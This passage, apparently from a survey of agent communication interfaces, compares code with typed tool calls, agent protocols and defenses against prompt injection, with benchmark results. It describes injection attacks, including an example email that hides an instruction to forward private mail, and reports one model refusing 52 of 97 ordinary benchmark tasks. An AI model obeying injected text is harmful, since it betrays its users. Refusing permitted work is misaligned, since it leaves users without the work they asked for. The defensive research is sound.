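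The limit of ten turns per agent may have exaggerated the difference, because code can fit many calls into one turn. Unsuccessful attempts always ran to the limit, so the averages imply that GPT-4's successful attempts took about 4.0 turns with code and 5.4 with JSON. Some of the failed JSON attempts might have succeeded with more turns. The JSON format also allowed only one call per action, whereas many current models can make several typed calls at once.

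Code did not help weak models much. Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters solved 11.0% of the tasks with code and 3.7% with JSON, but the best open model solved slightly more with JSON (15.9%) than with code (13.4%). Claude Instant also solved more with JSON (31.7%) than with code (20.7%).

### Tokens saved and tasks solved

With typed calls, every tool definition and result normally enters the model's context. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (discussed in Willison, 2025) gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into Salesforce, a customer database. The model has to read the transcript as the result of one call and write it out as an argument of the next, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. If the model writes a program instead, the transcript can go from one tool to the other without entering the context. The model can also open only the definitions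 it needs.

Anthropic estimates that this approach cuts token use from 150,000 to 2,000. The figures come from a worked example rather than an experiment, and the post gives no results for task success. Part of the saving comes from loading fewer tool definitions, which doesn't require code. With Anthropic's tool search, a model can search for a relevant tool, load its definition, and then make an ordinary typed call.

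The table compares the company's measurements of both methods. The February 2026 figures are for a version in which the model writes code to filter web pages before reading them. They come from Mintlify's *Advanced tool use*, a third-party guide.

| Change | Interface | Tokens | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for tool definitions (2025) | Typed calls | About 77,000 → 8,700 before work starts | Opus 4: 49% → 74%; Opus 4.5: 79.5% → 88.1% |
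| Call tools from code (2025) | Code | 43,588 → 27,297 on research tasks | Internal retrieval: 25.6% → 28.5%; GAIA: 46.5% → 51.2% |
| Filter web results with code (2026) | Code | 24% fewer input tokens on average | BrowseComp: Sonnet 4.6, 33.3% → 46.6%; Opus 4.6, 45.3% → 61.6% |

GAIA's questions require tools and documents, and BrowseComp's questions are about facts that are hard to find online. The first two rows come from Anthropic, which had just released both features. Neither page gives the number of tasks or a margin of error for these results.

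Calling tools from code saved 37% of the tokens but raised scores by only three to five points. Tool search raised scores by 9 to 25 points while leaving the calls just as restricted. The tests were different, so the larger gain doesn't mean that tool search is more effective. But it does show that a system with typed calls can do badly because unnecessary tool definitions fill its context, and a developer who switched to code might wrongly blame the calls themselves.

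Filtering web pages with code produced larger gains, but a shorter context may again be responsible. Code lets the model express more in what it sends, and often reduces what it gets back. In another of Anthropic's examples, the agent must find which team members exceeded their travel budget. With typed calls, it receives more than 2,000 expense items and adds them up itself. With code, it receives only the names and totals of the two or three people who overspent. The program acts like the function Π in PACT, except that the model decides what to cut.

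Using fewer tokens doesn't always reduce the cost. According to Mintlify, the filtering may slightly raise the cost of using Opus 4.6 because the model writes more complicated code.

Because code can do more than a typed call, it is also harder to check. A program can compare a typed call with a list of permitted tools and values before running it, but there is no general method for predicting everything that code will do. Anthropic notes that code written by an agent needs a secure environment with limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls don't need. The two interfaces can also be combined. In Anthropic's version of calling tools from code, the program pauses at each tool and sends the developer a typed request, which other software can still check. This lets the model combine calls in code without loosening the restrictions on each call.

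### Benchmarks of agent-to-agent protocols

*ProtocolBench* (Du, Su and colleagues, 2025) compared A2A with three rival standards for connecting agents: ACP, from IBM; ANP, which adds verified identities and end-to-end encryption; and Agora. It kept the model, prompts, tools and topology the same and replaced only the software that carried the messages, so the comparison may not measure the cost of structure.

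In one test, agents answered GAIA questions about documents. In another, four workers processed 1,000 search queries. For the failure test, Du and colleagues arranged eight agents in a ring and shut down three every two minutes. The table gives the average number of GAIA tasks completed, the mean delay per query, the share of its earlier answer rate that the ring kept after a failure, and its recovery time.

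| Protocol | GAIA tasks completed | Mean delay | Answer rate kept | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | 9.29 | 9.70 s | 98.9% | 8.00 s |
| ACP | 5.25 | 9.66 s | 92.4% | 8.05 s |
| ANP | 7.28 | 11.36 s | 87.0% | 8.00 s |
| Agora | 6.27 | 13.14 s | 81.3% | 8.00 s |

The message format accounts for very little of the delay. Encoding and decoding took between 0.13 and 4 milliseconds per message with four agents, and at most 33.6 milliseconds with 32. But Agora was nearly 3.5 seconds slower than ACP. Du and colleagues attribute such differences to negotiation and session management. The systems also may not have handled every query in the same way, because ANP's fastest response took 0.24 seconds and ACP's fastest took 6.88 seconds, although both used the same model.

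Even before the failures, the answer rate was only about 15% for every protocol. Du and colleagues treat these rates as a rough sign of whether messages still got through, not as a measure of accuracy. They suggest that A2A withstood the failures best because an agent has little connection information to restore after a restart.

Another experiment by Du and colleagues gives an idea of how much the results depend on the surrounding software. They built a router that selects a protocol for each task. For the failure test it selected A2A, and the agents recovered in 6.55 seconds, compared with 8.00 for A2A without the router. This difference of 1.45 seconds within one protocol is larger than the earlier difference of 0.05 seconds among the four protocols. For the search queries the router selected ACP, and the standard deviation of the delay rose from 1.08 to 2.87 seconds.

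The most striking result is on GAIA, where A2A completed 77% more tasks than ACP. The form of the messages can't easily explain this gap, because the agents had the same prompts and could send the same content through either protocol. Du and colleagues credit A2A's light message format and its descriptions of agents, but they give no confidence intervals for this test. None of the four protocols limits messages to a small set of fields, so the benchmark compares implementations of fairly open channels and does not measure how much a narrow channel reduces performance.

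### Prose for rare requests, routines for common ones

Agora is designed on the assumption that the best interface depends on how often agents use it. In *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024), agents can start in prose and agree on a structured format when they keep exchanging the same kind of request. They record the format in a protocol document, a plain-text description that any other agent can download and use. Each agent can then have its model write a routine, an ordinary program that handles the messages. *Beyond Message Passing* (2026) describes the result as a gradual move from unstructured dialogue to fully specified exchanges.

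In one demonstration, an agent that manages guided tours in London asks a weather agent for forecasts. After a few exchanges in prose, they agree that each request will contain a location and a date, and each reply will contain a temperature, the amount of precipitation and one of four conditions (sunny, cloudy, rainy or snowy). From then on, the agents can exchange forecasts without using their language models.

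Agreeing on the format and writing the routines cost $0.043, while an exchange in prose cost about $0.020. If the routines cost almost nothing to run, the agents save money from the third exchange on, since three exchanges in prose would cost $0.060.

Marro and colleagues also built a network of 100 agents and gave it 1,000 requests, such as ordering food or booking a hotel. The requests cost $36.23 when the agents used only prose and $7.67 when they used Agora. Some agents sent far more requests than others, which favored Agora because it benefits from repetition. The cost comparison does not include how many requests each network completed correctly.

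These savings depend on restricting messages to a narrow format, because an ordinary program can't reliably interpret free prose. They are larger than shorter messages alone could produce, because the program handles the exchange without a model. In ProtocolBench's queue, by contrast, a model processed every query, so Agora had less opportunity to save work.

A fixed routine can lose information in the way Chu and Shen described. For example, the weather format has no value for fog. If the routine stops with an error, the agents can return to prose, but if it reports fog as "cloudy", neither agent will notice the loss.

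### Narrowness, training and implementation

Training probably explains much of the remaining difference between JSON and plain language. In Johnson and colleagues' study, plain language helped open-weight models by 26.1 points and closed models by only 10.6. They suggest that the makers of closed models spend more on training for typed calls. Wang, Chen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for JSON's better results with closed models on single calls. If this is right, JSON's disadvantage should shrink as more developers train their models to use tools. GPT-5's results are consistent with this, since it did nearly as well with JSON as with plain language. A narrower set of choices can't explain the difference, because the plain-language list allowed the same choices as the typed calls.

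The clearest disadvantage of typed calls is that they limit how a model can combine tools. In the CodeAct tasks, the strongest model solved 18 fewer of the 82 tasks with JSON than with code. Even this disadvantage depends on which tools the developer provides. For the travel budget, a developer could write a tool called find_overspending that takes a department and a quarter, does all the calculations and returns the names. The model would then need only one typed call, and its context would stay as small as with code. But the developer has to know in advance that someone will ask this question, so code is most useful for combinations that nobody planned for.

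## What typed channels cost when they are used for security

Developers in the studies above mostly narrowed messages to save tokens or make them easier for a program to read. Some security designs narrow messages so that one part of a system cannot give instructions to another. The narrower interface also limits what the whole system can do.

The threat is prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in text that an agent will read. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text, so it may follow the hidden instruction as if the user had given it.

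### The two-model design

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing an assistant's work between two models. The planner receives the user's request and chooses which tools to call. It never reads untrusted text such as emails and web pages, which go to a reader model that has no tools.

The planner still has to use what the reader finds. In Willison's version, a program stores the reader's output in a variable, and the planner sees only the variable's name, which it can use in instructions such as "send #summary_1 to the user". Such an opaque reference can stand for any content, even a whole email, but the planner can't base a decision on that content.

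Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues (2025), in *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation*, also let the planner see some values that are too limited to hold an instruction: integers, decimal numbers, Booleans (true or false) and choices from a list the developer wrote in advance. They cap the length of lists because a long list of numbers could encode text.

### A date from an email

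Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a dental appointment to the date in the clinic's latest email. The email contains the date (14 October 2026), a request that the patient bring an X-ray, and a hostile instruction to forward the user's private mail.

1. The planner reads only the user's request. It plans to fetch the email, get the date and move the appointment.
2. A program fetches the email and gives it to the reader, with a schema that has three integer fields.
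3. The reader returns {"year": 2026, "month": 10, "day": 14}.
4. The program checks that this is a real date and moves the appointment.

The hostile instruction stops at the reader, which has no email tool to carry it out and no field to pass it on in. The sender can still give a false date, but can't cause any other action.

The schema also excludes the request to bring an X-ray, because it too is an instruction in prose. The developer could add a Boolean field for the X-ray, but would have to anticipate the request.

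### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL, a Google DeepMind design, in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, the planner writes its plan in a restricted form of Python, and an interpreter runs it and makes the tool calls. The interpreter records where each value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these records and allows or blocks the call.

The usual test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated workspace, banking, Slack and travel settings, and a set of attacks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) summarizes CaMeL's original result there as "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) later divided the AgentDojo tools among two to four specialized agents under an orchestrator and found much larger performance losses for most models.

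They compared unprotected agents with two versions of CaMeL. In the first, each agent ran CaMeL but could still write freely to the others. The second, multi-CaMeL, also restricted messages between agents. The orchestrator had to put its instructions in one field and anything derived from tool output in another, which the receiving agent's planner could not read. The table gives the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

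| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 (45 tasks without refusals) | 91.1% | 84.4% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |

Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. GPT-5.5 completed 84 tasks without protection, 71 with CaMeL in each agent and 64 with multi-CaMeL.

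The gap between the last two columns approximates how much performance agents lose when messages between them are restricted for security. It ranges from zero for Fable 5 to 15.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Pro. For GPT-5.5, the gap is seven tasks, which could be due to chance.

On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. None of the attacks worked on GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL, so for that model the benchmark shows a performance loss and no security benefit. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed.

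They also ran 112 tasks from AssetOpsBench, a benchmark about managing industrial equipment, where restricting the messages lowered scores by another 3.2 points on average. They call this loss modest and note that the confidence intervals overlap for every model. But the average combines a 16.1-point loss for GPT-4.1 with a 6.3-point gain for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, and overlapping intervals don't rule out a real difference. If the two GPT-4.1 scores are treated as independent samples, a standard test gives *p* ≈ 0.01.

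Most of the failures occurred because the planner had to commit to a plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that gets an unexpected result can call another tool, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the branches already in its program. In some AssetOpsBench tasks, an agent could not find data for the requested period and returned data for a nearby one, and the orchestrator's program continued anyway. Peters-Gill and colleagues had switched off CaMeL's security policies, so all these losses come from separating planning from reading. Active policies could block further calls.

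*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL also used more tokens than any other defense it compared. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the median task took 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defense.

### FIDES

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) introduced FIDES, which hides less from the planner. The planner works step by step and sees trusted results directly. A program replaces a result with a variable only if the result is less trusted than what the planner has already read. The planner can ask a separate reader about the variable or open it. If it opens an untrusted variable, the program treats its later decisions as untrusted, and a policy then blocks many consequential actions, such as sending money.

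Costa and colleagues classified the AgentDojo tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the tools return. The table shows the share of these data-dependent tasks alongside the results for OpenAI's o1. The averages weight each setting equally.

| Setting | Data-dependent tasks | Ordinary agent | FIDES, policy off | FIDES, policy on | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 5.0% | 70.0% | 77.5% | 64.5% | 5.5 |
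| Travel | 10.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% | 68.0% | 14.0 |
| Banking | 43.8% | 96.2% | 78.8% | 56.2% | 40.0 |
| Slack | 42.9% | 87.6% | 79.0% | 54.3% | 33.3 |
| Average | 25.4% | 84.0% | 77.6% | 60.8% | 23.2 |

The losses are small where few tasks are data-dependent and large where many are. Four settings are too few to establish a precise relationship, but Costa and colleagues also found that data dependence caused individual failures with GPT-4o. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, such as to schedule a payment. The policy blocks the payment once the agent has read the file.

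With GPT-4o, the average fell from 84.3% for an ordinary agent to 60.6% with the policy off and 50.0% with it on. Hiding data in variables lowered the average by 23.7 points, and the policy lowered it by another 10.6. The stronger model, o1, was much better at working with variables, losing 6.4 points, but it lost more to the policy, at 16.8 points.

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with o1 than a basic agent under the same policy. They call the loss relative to unprotected systems modest, which is much more accurate for the workspace tasks than for the banking tasks. They give no token counts but say that questions to the reader add turns and tokens.

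Some successes were also accidental. In one banking task, the agent has to change the user's password if it finds a suspicious transaction. GPT-4o judged a transaction suspicious by its amount alone and did not read the untrusted description, so the policy allowed the password change.

### Why a better model can't remove all of the loss

Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if at least one sequence of actions, not counting calls to the model itself, solves it whatever data the agent's tools hold. "Summarize my latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague" is data-independent. The agent always fetches the emails, has the reader summarize them and sends the result, so it needs only opaque references to the data.

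The task "If one of these emails asks for a meeting, add it to my calendar" is data-dependent because whether the agent creates an event depends on what the emails say. The planner needs only one bit from them to decide, so the reader returns true or false. If true, the planner has the reader store the meeting details in a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar. A policy can allow this because a Boolean has little room for an attack.

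With *k* Booleans, the planner can distinguish at most 2ᵏ cases, and it needs a suitable action for each. A task such as "do what the file says" has no such list of cases, because the file might contain a request for any payment, a change of address or something the developer never considered. A channel that could carry all these requests could also carry a hostile one. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise states that two-model designs cannot solve tasks in which untrusted data specifies the sequence of actions.

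In Chu and Shen's terms, the message format is insufficient for these tasks, but adding a free-text field would remove the protection. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) deliberately accepts this limit. Its guiding principle is that untrusted input must never be able to trigger a consequential action.

Typed values can still make some tasks possible. Jacob and colleagues describe an agent that fixes bugs from public reports. If the planner doesn't have the reports, it has to guess which of perhaps thousands of files is faulty. Their design gives the planner the file name, line number and bug type. In the earlier example, the planner could receive parse_date as a choice from a list of the program's functions, but "rejects two-digit years" would have to become a category. For online shopping, their reader turns each product review into two scores from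 0 to 10, for how strongly it supports the product and how relevant it is.

The researchers report strong usefulness and no successful attacks in three case studies, though they designed each set of fields for one particular job. The FIDES evaluation did not enforce output types in this way, so its losses on data-dependent tasks might shrink with suitable fields.

### Designs from 2026

Security restrictions still lower performance in newer systems. *SPA* (2026) has the planner write its plan first and then checks how information would flow through it. On AgentDojo, these checks lowered task success from 53.0% to 29.0%. They stopped about 53% of runs, typically because a plan used untrusted output as an argument for a more trusted tool. Only four of 949 attacks succeeded without the checks, so in this test the checks prevented four attacks while lowering task success by 24 points.

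Other researchers try to continue a task after a check blocks one step, which *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) calls controlled continuation. *APPA* (2026) uses the policy to guide the agent's recovery. In the harder version of its tests, it completed 69.2% to 76.7% of tasks without a successful attack, depending on the model, compared with 35.8% to 45.0% for one FIDES configuration. Control versions with the protection open completed 90.0% to 92.5% of tasks, but 30.0% to 39.5% of attacks succeeded. If these figures are comparable, APPA recovered more than half of the tasks that this FIDES configuration lost. The figures don't come from AgentDojo, and a different FIDES policy might do better.

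How agents are connected can also affect the loss. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated teams in which an agent that handles sensitive information is itself treated as sensitive, as are its later tool calls. With five working agents and 20 calls, four of which involved sensitive information, sending everything through a central agent raised the share of calls treated as sensitive by about 5 percentage points compared with direct links. Across nine topologies, teams with more links tended to have fewer sensitive calls (rank correlation −0.96). A developer who removes links to save tokens may therefore lose more actions to security checks. However, no topology removed the problem, and the simulation counted sensitive calls rather than failed tasks.

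### Security restrictions compared with formats alone

These losses are much larger than those from a simple format. GPT-4o lost nothing with Fan's schema with one reasoning field, 14 points with the full nested schema, and 34 points on AgentDojo with FIDES and its policy. The tasks differ, so the ratio between these losses means little. The causes also differ. CaMeL's planner writes code, which suited most closed models in the CodeAct tests with several tools, so awkward syntax probably doesn't explain CaMeL's losses.

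Delayed formatting can't recover these losses. The reader can't send the planner information about an action that its fields don't cover, however long it reasons about the bill.

The performance loss depends mainly on the task. An assistant that summarizes documents or copies dates into a calendar may lose little. One that carries out written requests from strangers can no longer do that part of its job, because the restriction is meant to prevent it.

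## Which interfaces developers use in deployed systems

Common frameworks for building agents restrict messages much less than CaMeL and FIDES do. Typically, the software fixes a message's recipient and its fields, and the agent can write any text in one of those fields.

### What one agent can send another

| Framework or product | What the receiving agent gets | What the software fixes |
|---|---|---|
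| AutoGen group chat | Every earlier message | Who speaks next |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | The whole conversation in a group chat, or one message in a workflow | The type of each workflow message |
| LangGraph | A shared record that agents read and update | The record's fields and their types |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | The conversation so far, unless the developer filters it | Which agent takes over, and any required fields |
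| Claude Code subagents | A prompt from the main agent, which gets a result back | The fields around the prompt |
| Claude Code agent teams | Messages in prose and a shared task list | The message layout and the states of a task |

Microsoft introduced the Agent Framework in October 2025 as the successor to AutoGen. Besides group chats, it has workflows, in which the developer connects a series of steps and declares the type of message each step accepts. The type can be a strict record or plain text.

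LangChain's LangGraph gives agents a shared record called the state. The developer declares its fields, which usually include a list of chat messages, so agents can hold an unrestricted conversation inside a typed record. LangChain's *Choosing the right multi-agent architecture* describes four common designs (subagents, skills, handoffs and routers), which differ in how they coordinate tasks and manage this state.

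In the OpenAI Agents SDK, one agent hands a conversation to another by calling a tool. The developer can require certain fields with the handoff, and OpenAI's documentation gives the example of an escalation with a "reason" field that accepts any text.

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, works in much the same way. A developer's blog, alexop.dev, reproduces a call that starts a new agent. The call has short fields for a description and the agent's type, name, team and model, followed by a prompt in ordinary prose that tells the agent to check that a website's main pages respond correctly.

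A subagent in Claude Code normally reports only to the agent that started it, whereas members of an agent team write to each other directly. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, each member's mailbox is a JSON file. Claude Code checks every entry against the message format and deletes those that don't fit. A valid entry can contain plain text or a structured message, such as a request to approve a plan or shut down.

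Teams can also coordinate through a typed task list. Each task is pending, in progress or completed, and no agent can claim a task until the tasks it depends on are complete, so the software can enforce the order of the work without interpreting prose. But a typed message doesn't guarantee that anyone checks its content. When a team member submits a plan for approval, Claude Code approves it immediately, without a review by the lead agent.

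Claude Code also lets separate sessions message each other. Anthropic's *Message your other Claude Code sessions* defines a message as a piece of text, which never includes the sender's conversation history or files. The documentation's example is two short sentences that report that a database migration has finished, name the new column and tell the other session it can safely update its copy of the code. Messages have a size limit but no schema for their content.

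In Claude Code, Anthropic limits what a message from another session can authorize. The message can't approve a pending permission request, and Claude Code never executes a command that appears in its text. The user can also set a session to hold or refuse incoming messages. Unlike the typed fields in the security designs, these rules let hostile text reach the receiving agent. That text can't grant the agent new permissions, but it might still lead the agent to misuse the ones it already has.

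### The argument over shared context

In June 2025, two companies published advice a day apart that seemed to conflict. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published first. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) argued that teams of agents were too fragile for serious use and gave AutoGen as an example of the wrong approach.

Yan, a co-founder of Cognition, imagines two agents building a copy of the game Flappy Bird, one making the background and the other the bird. The first misunderstands and makes a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second makes a bird that moves nothing like the original. A third agent then has to combine them.

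Yan recommends sharing the full record of an agent's work instead of individual messages. In Yan's view, giving both agents the original request is not enough. In a real system, the request usually comes out of a long conversation, and the coordinating agent may have used several tools before dividing the work. Any detail from those steps could affect how an agent should interpret its part.

Two agents working at the same time can't see each other's choices, even if both have the full record of earlier work. They might draw the bird and the background in different styles because nobody specified one. Yan's second principle is that actions carry implicit decisions, and conflicting decisions produce bad results.

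This argument applies to free prose as much as to typed messages. An agent that picks a drawing style implicitly won't mention it in either format. The agents in Liu's games with hidden rules had a similar problem. Yan's post offers Cognition's experience and a few examples as evidence, but no measurements.

Yan prefers a single agent that does everything in sequence. For tasks too long for one context window, his design adds another model that compresses the history into key details, events and decisions. Cognition has fine-tuned a smaller model to do this, though Yan warns that the compression is hard to get right. The compressed history is a restricted channel, much like the Π in PACT, so Cognition sometimes restricts communication even though it argued for sharing everything.

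The next day, Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) described a lead agent that divides a question among several subagents, which search independently and return condensed results. A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead and Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. One task was to find the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500. The team succeeded by dividing up the companies, while the single agent failed because it searched slowly in sequence.

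The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that agents use about four times as many tokens as a chat and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance, and Anthropic attributes the success of multi-agent systems mainly to their using enough tokens to solve the problem. It doesn't report what one agent would have scored with the same number of tokens, so the 90.2% doesn't measure how well the agents communicated.

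The two companies disagreed less than the titles of their posts suggest. Anthropic warned that teams were a poor fit for work where all agents need the same context, and said most coding tasks offer fewer opportunities for parallel work than research does. Yan was writing mainly about coding. A subagent that only looks up information can't introduce a conflicting design decision into the code, and Yan approved of how Claude Code used subagents to answer well-defined questions.

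### What the two companies have said since

In a September 2025 session, Yan still argued that information gets lost when agents pass it on (reported in jxnl.co's *Why Cognition does not use multi-agent systems*, 2025). By April 2026, Cognition was selling its own multi-agent systems. Yan (2026) reports in *Multi-Agents* that they work best when only one agent makes changes and the others contribute advice or criticism.

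The amount of context that Cognition's agents share depends on what the receiving agent has to do. Devin Review, for example, checks code written by the coding agent Devin, and Cognition found that it works best when it starts without any of Devin's context. It finds an average of two bugs in each pull request, and about 58% of them are severe.

Yan gives several reasons. A reviewer that hasn't seen the instructions has to work out what the code does from the code itself, and can question a choice that the user mistakenly asked for. Its context is also much shorter than the context of an agent that has worked for hours, and models tend to reason less well over long contexts. The reviewer can still read the rest of the code. The coding agent then uses what it knows about the user's wishes to decide which bug reports to act on.

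In Cognition's "smart friend" design, a cheaper model calls a stronger one for help, and the stronger model receives a copy of the cheaper model's entire context. If the cheaper model selected what to send, it might leave out a fact the stronger model needs, which is a failure of selection in Chu and Shen's terms. Cognition also found that broad questions to the stronger model, such as what to do next, worked better than specific ones.

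Sharing everything did not fully solve the problem, because Cognition's own SWE-1.5 model was too weak to know when it needed help or what to ask. The design worked well when both models were among the strongest available, such as Claude and GPT. Yan gives no scores for either version or for a reviewer that shares the coding agent's context, so nobody outside the company can tell how large these effects are.

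In a third design, a manager agent divides a large project among several copies of Devin and coordinates them through an internal MCP connection. The managers gave overly detailed instructions even when they had little information about the code, and wrote them as if the other agents had information they had never been given. Agents also didn't share useful findings with each other by default. Yan says each problem took dedicated work to fix, and attributes the last one to the models never having been trained in settings where they needed to send such messages.

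Anthropic, meanwhile, became more cautious about multi-agent systems. Its January 2026 post *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)* estimates that they use three to ten times as many tokens as a single agent for equivalent tasks. In one experiment, a team with a planner, an implementer, a tester and a reviewer used more tokens on coordination than on the work. The post recommends dividing a project according to the context each agent needs. For example, the agent that writes a feature should also write its tests, because its context already includes the reasons for each choice.

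Three months later, Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommended that most developers start with one lead agent and several subagents. The main weakness it described is that the lead agent has to relay findings between subagents, and important details often get lost after several handoffs. For example, if a subagent that checks security finds a flaw that affects another subagent's analysis of the architecture, the lead agent has to notice the connection and pass the finding on.

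Letting every agent read and write a shared store avoids this bottleneck, but Anthropic warns that agents may then keep responding to each other without making progress. Agent teams are still experimental and off by default in Claude Code. Yan likewise calls networks of agents that negotiate freely "mostly a distraction". Both companies therefore restrict which agents can communicate, but let them write most of the content in prose.

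### Interfaces that developers have widened or narrowed

Code editing is the clearest case of developers abandoning a strict format for performance. In 2024, many models were bad at writing diffs, which list exactly which lines to remove and add. Developers, including those at Cognition, found it more reliable to have a large model explain the change in prose and a small model rewrite the whole file. Yan reports that this also often failed, because the small model misread slight ambiguities in the explanation. By mid-2025, a single model more often chose and made the edit in one step.

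Prose thus replaced the strict format at a time when models handled that format badly, and a design with no handoff then replaced prose. Newer models also seem to handle format requests better, based on Lee and colleagues' results for closed models.

*Seeing like an agent* describes how Anthropic chose a more structured interface for Claude Code to ask users questions. The model became confused when developers added questions to the plans it wrote, and it didn't reliably follow a text layout they specified for questions. AskUserQuestion, a separate tool with set fields, worked. The same team later replaced a simple to-do list tool, which had helped earlier models but constrained newer ones, with a tool that can record which tasks depend on others and lets agents coordinate their work. Neither case involved a controlled comparison, and the first concerns messages to a person, but they show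 developers choosing more structure for asking questions and less for managing tasks.

In Anthropic's research system, the lead agent at first gave subagents short instructions, such as to research the semiconductor shortage. One subagent looked into the 2021 car chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic concluded that every instruction needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits to the task. These instructions are more structured but also longer, so the structure helps by making the sender include information it would otherwise leave out. PACT's fields seem to work the same way.

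Developers also limit what a subagent returns. In an example from Anthropic's January post, a customer support agent working on a technical problem needs to know about an order. Looking it up directly would add more than 2,000 tokens to the agent's context, most of them irrelevant to the problem. Instead, a subagent reads the full order history, and the program passes on only the order's number, status and date in a sentence with a fixed format. Anthropic says the support agent receives the 50 to 100 tokens it needs. But if the fault affected only one version of the product, the agent would have to ask for the version, because the format doesn't include it.

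For long results, such as code or reports, the research team suggests that subagents save their work in a file and send the lead agent only a reference to it. This keeps the message short, and no information is lost because any agent that needs the details can open the file. The reference resembles a variable in the Dual LLM design, except that the lead agent may read the contents. A developer who wants short messages to save money rather than for security can therefore avoid much of the information loss that a fixed summary would cause.

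Anthropic has also let the model make some of these choices. For example, when Opus 4.6 filtered web results with code on BrowseComp, it decided which results to keep. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* presents this as moving the decision from the surrounding software to the model. The model can make a wider range of requests through this interface, but it usually reads less.

### How much freedom practitioners give their agents

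Cognition and Anthropic both sell agents and may not be typical of the companies that use them. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 306 practitioners and 20 detailed case studies based on interviews. Of the deployed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 74% depended mainly on human evaluation. The developers' biggest difficulty was making agents reliable.

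These figures measure how long agents work alone, not how they communicate with each other. But they suggest that many developers accept limits on what an agent can do in exchange for predictable behavior. An agent that stops for human input after ten steps also has less opportunity to build up the long, confusing exchanges that Anthropic and Cognition describe.

Anthropic has a similar impression of its customers. *Common workflow patterns for AI agents* (2026), which draws on work with dozens of teams, reports that three patterns cover the vast majority of uses: agents work in sequence, work in parallel, or take turns producing and evaluating a result. In all three, the developer decides in advance which agent receives whose output. The post is based on a supplier's experience rather than a survey, so it can't show how common each pattern is.

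### How often teams fail because of their messages

A better message format could help a lot if poor messages caused most failures. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced MAST, a classification of failures that is the best-known attempt to count their causes. Human experts studied 150 transcripts of teams at work and listed 14 types of failure. To check the definitions, several of them independently labelled the same transcripts. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. A language model then labelled more than 1,600 transcripts from seven frameworks.

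The researchers grouped the 14 failure types into problems with the system's design, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the results. Misalignment between agents accounted for 37% of failures in the first version of the paper and 32% in a later one, but this category includes much more than bad messages. Its most common type, at 13% to 14% of all failures, is an agent acting differently from what its own reasoning called for, which a stricter message format wouldn't prevent.

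Agents that withheld information accounted for less than 2% of failures. In one example, an agent knew that a login required a phone number as the username but didn't tell the agent trying to log in. A required field for the username format would have solved the problem, but only if the developer had foreseen it. Failing to ask for clarification was more common, at 7% to 12% depending on the version. A field for open questions might help here, if the receiver can reply.

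By this count, stricter messages could have prevented well under half of the misalignment failures, and so perhaps a tenth of all failures. The estimate is rough because the labels record what went wrong in a transcript and don't prove that it caused the team to fail. The study may also undercount information that an agent never mentioned, because this is harder to spot in a transcript than an action that contradicts the agent's reasoning. The transcripts came from models from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may fail differently.

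### Adoption of MCP and A2A

Both open standards have spread quickly. When Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, it counted more than 10,000 active public servers and over 97 million monthly downloads of the main software kits. When the Linux Foundation took over A2A in June 2025, it reported support from more than 100 companies. These numbers are not comparable. Automated systems download the same kit many times, and a company can support a standard without sending any messages through it.

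The adoption figures don't show whether restricting messages reduces performance. MCP's typed tool calls let developers connect a model to thousands of existing tools, a benefit that could easily outweigh a small loss of accuracy. A2A leaves the body of a message open, so its adoption is little evidence about the effects of narrow formats. The popularity of prose is equally weak evidence that prose performs better, since most frameworks use it by default and developers who never try a schema can't know what it would have changed.

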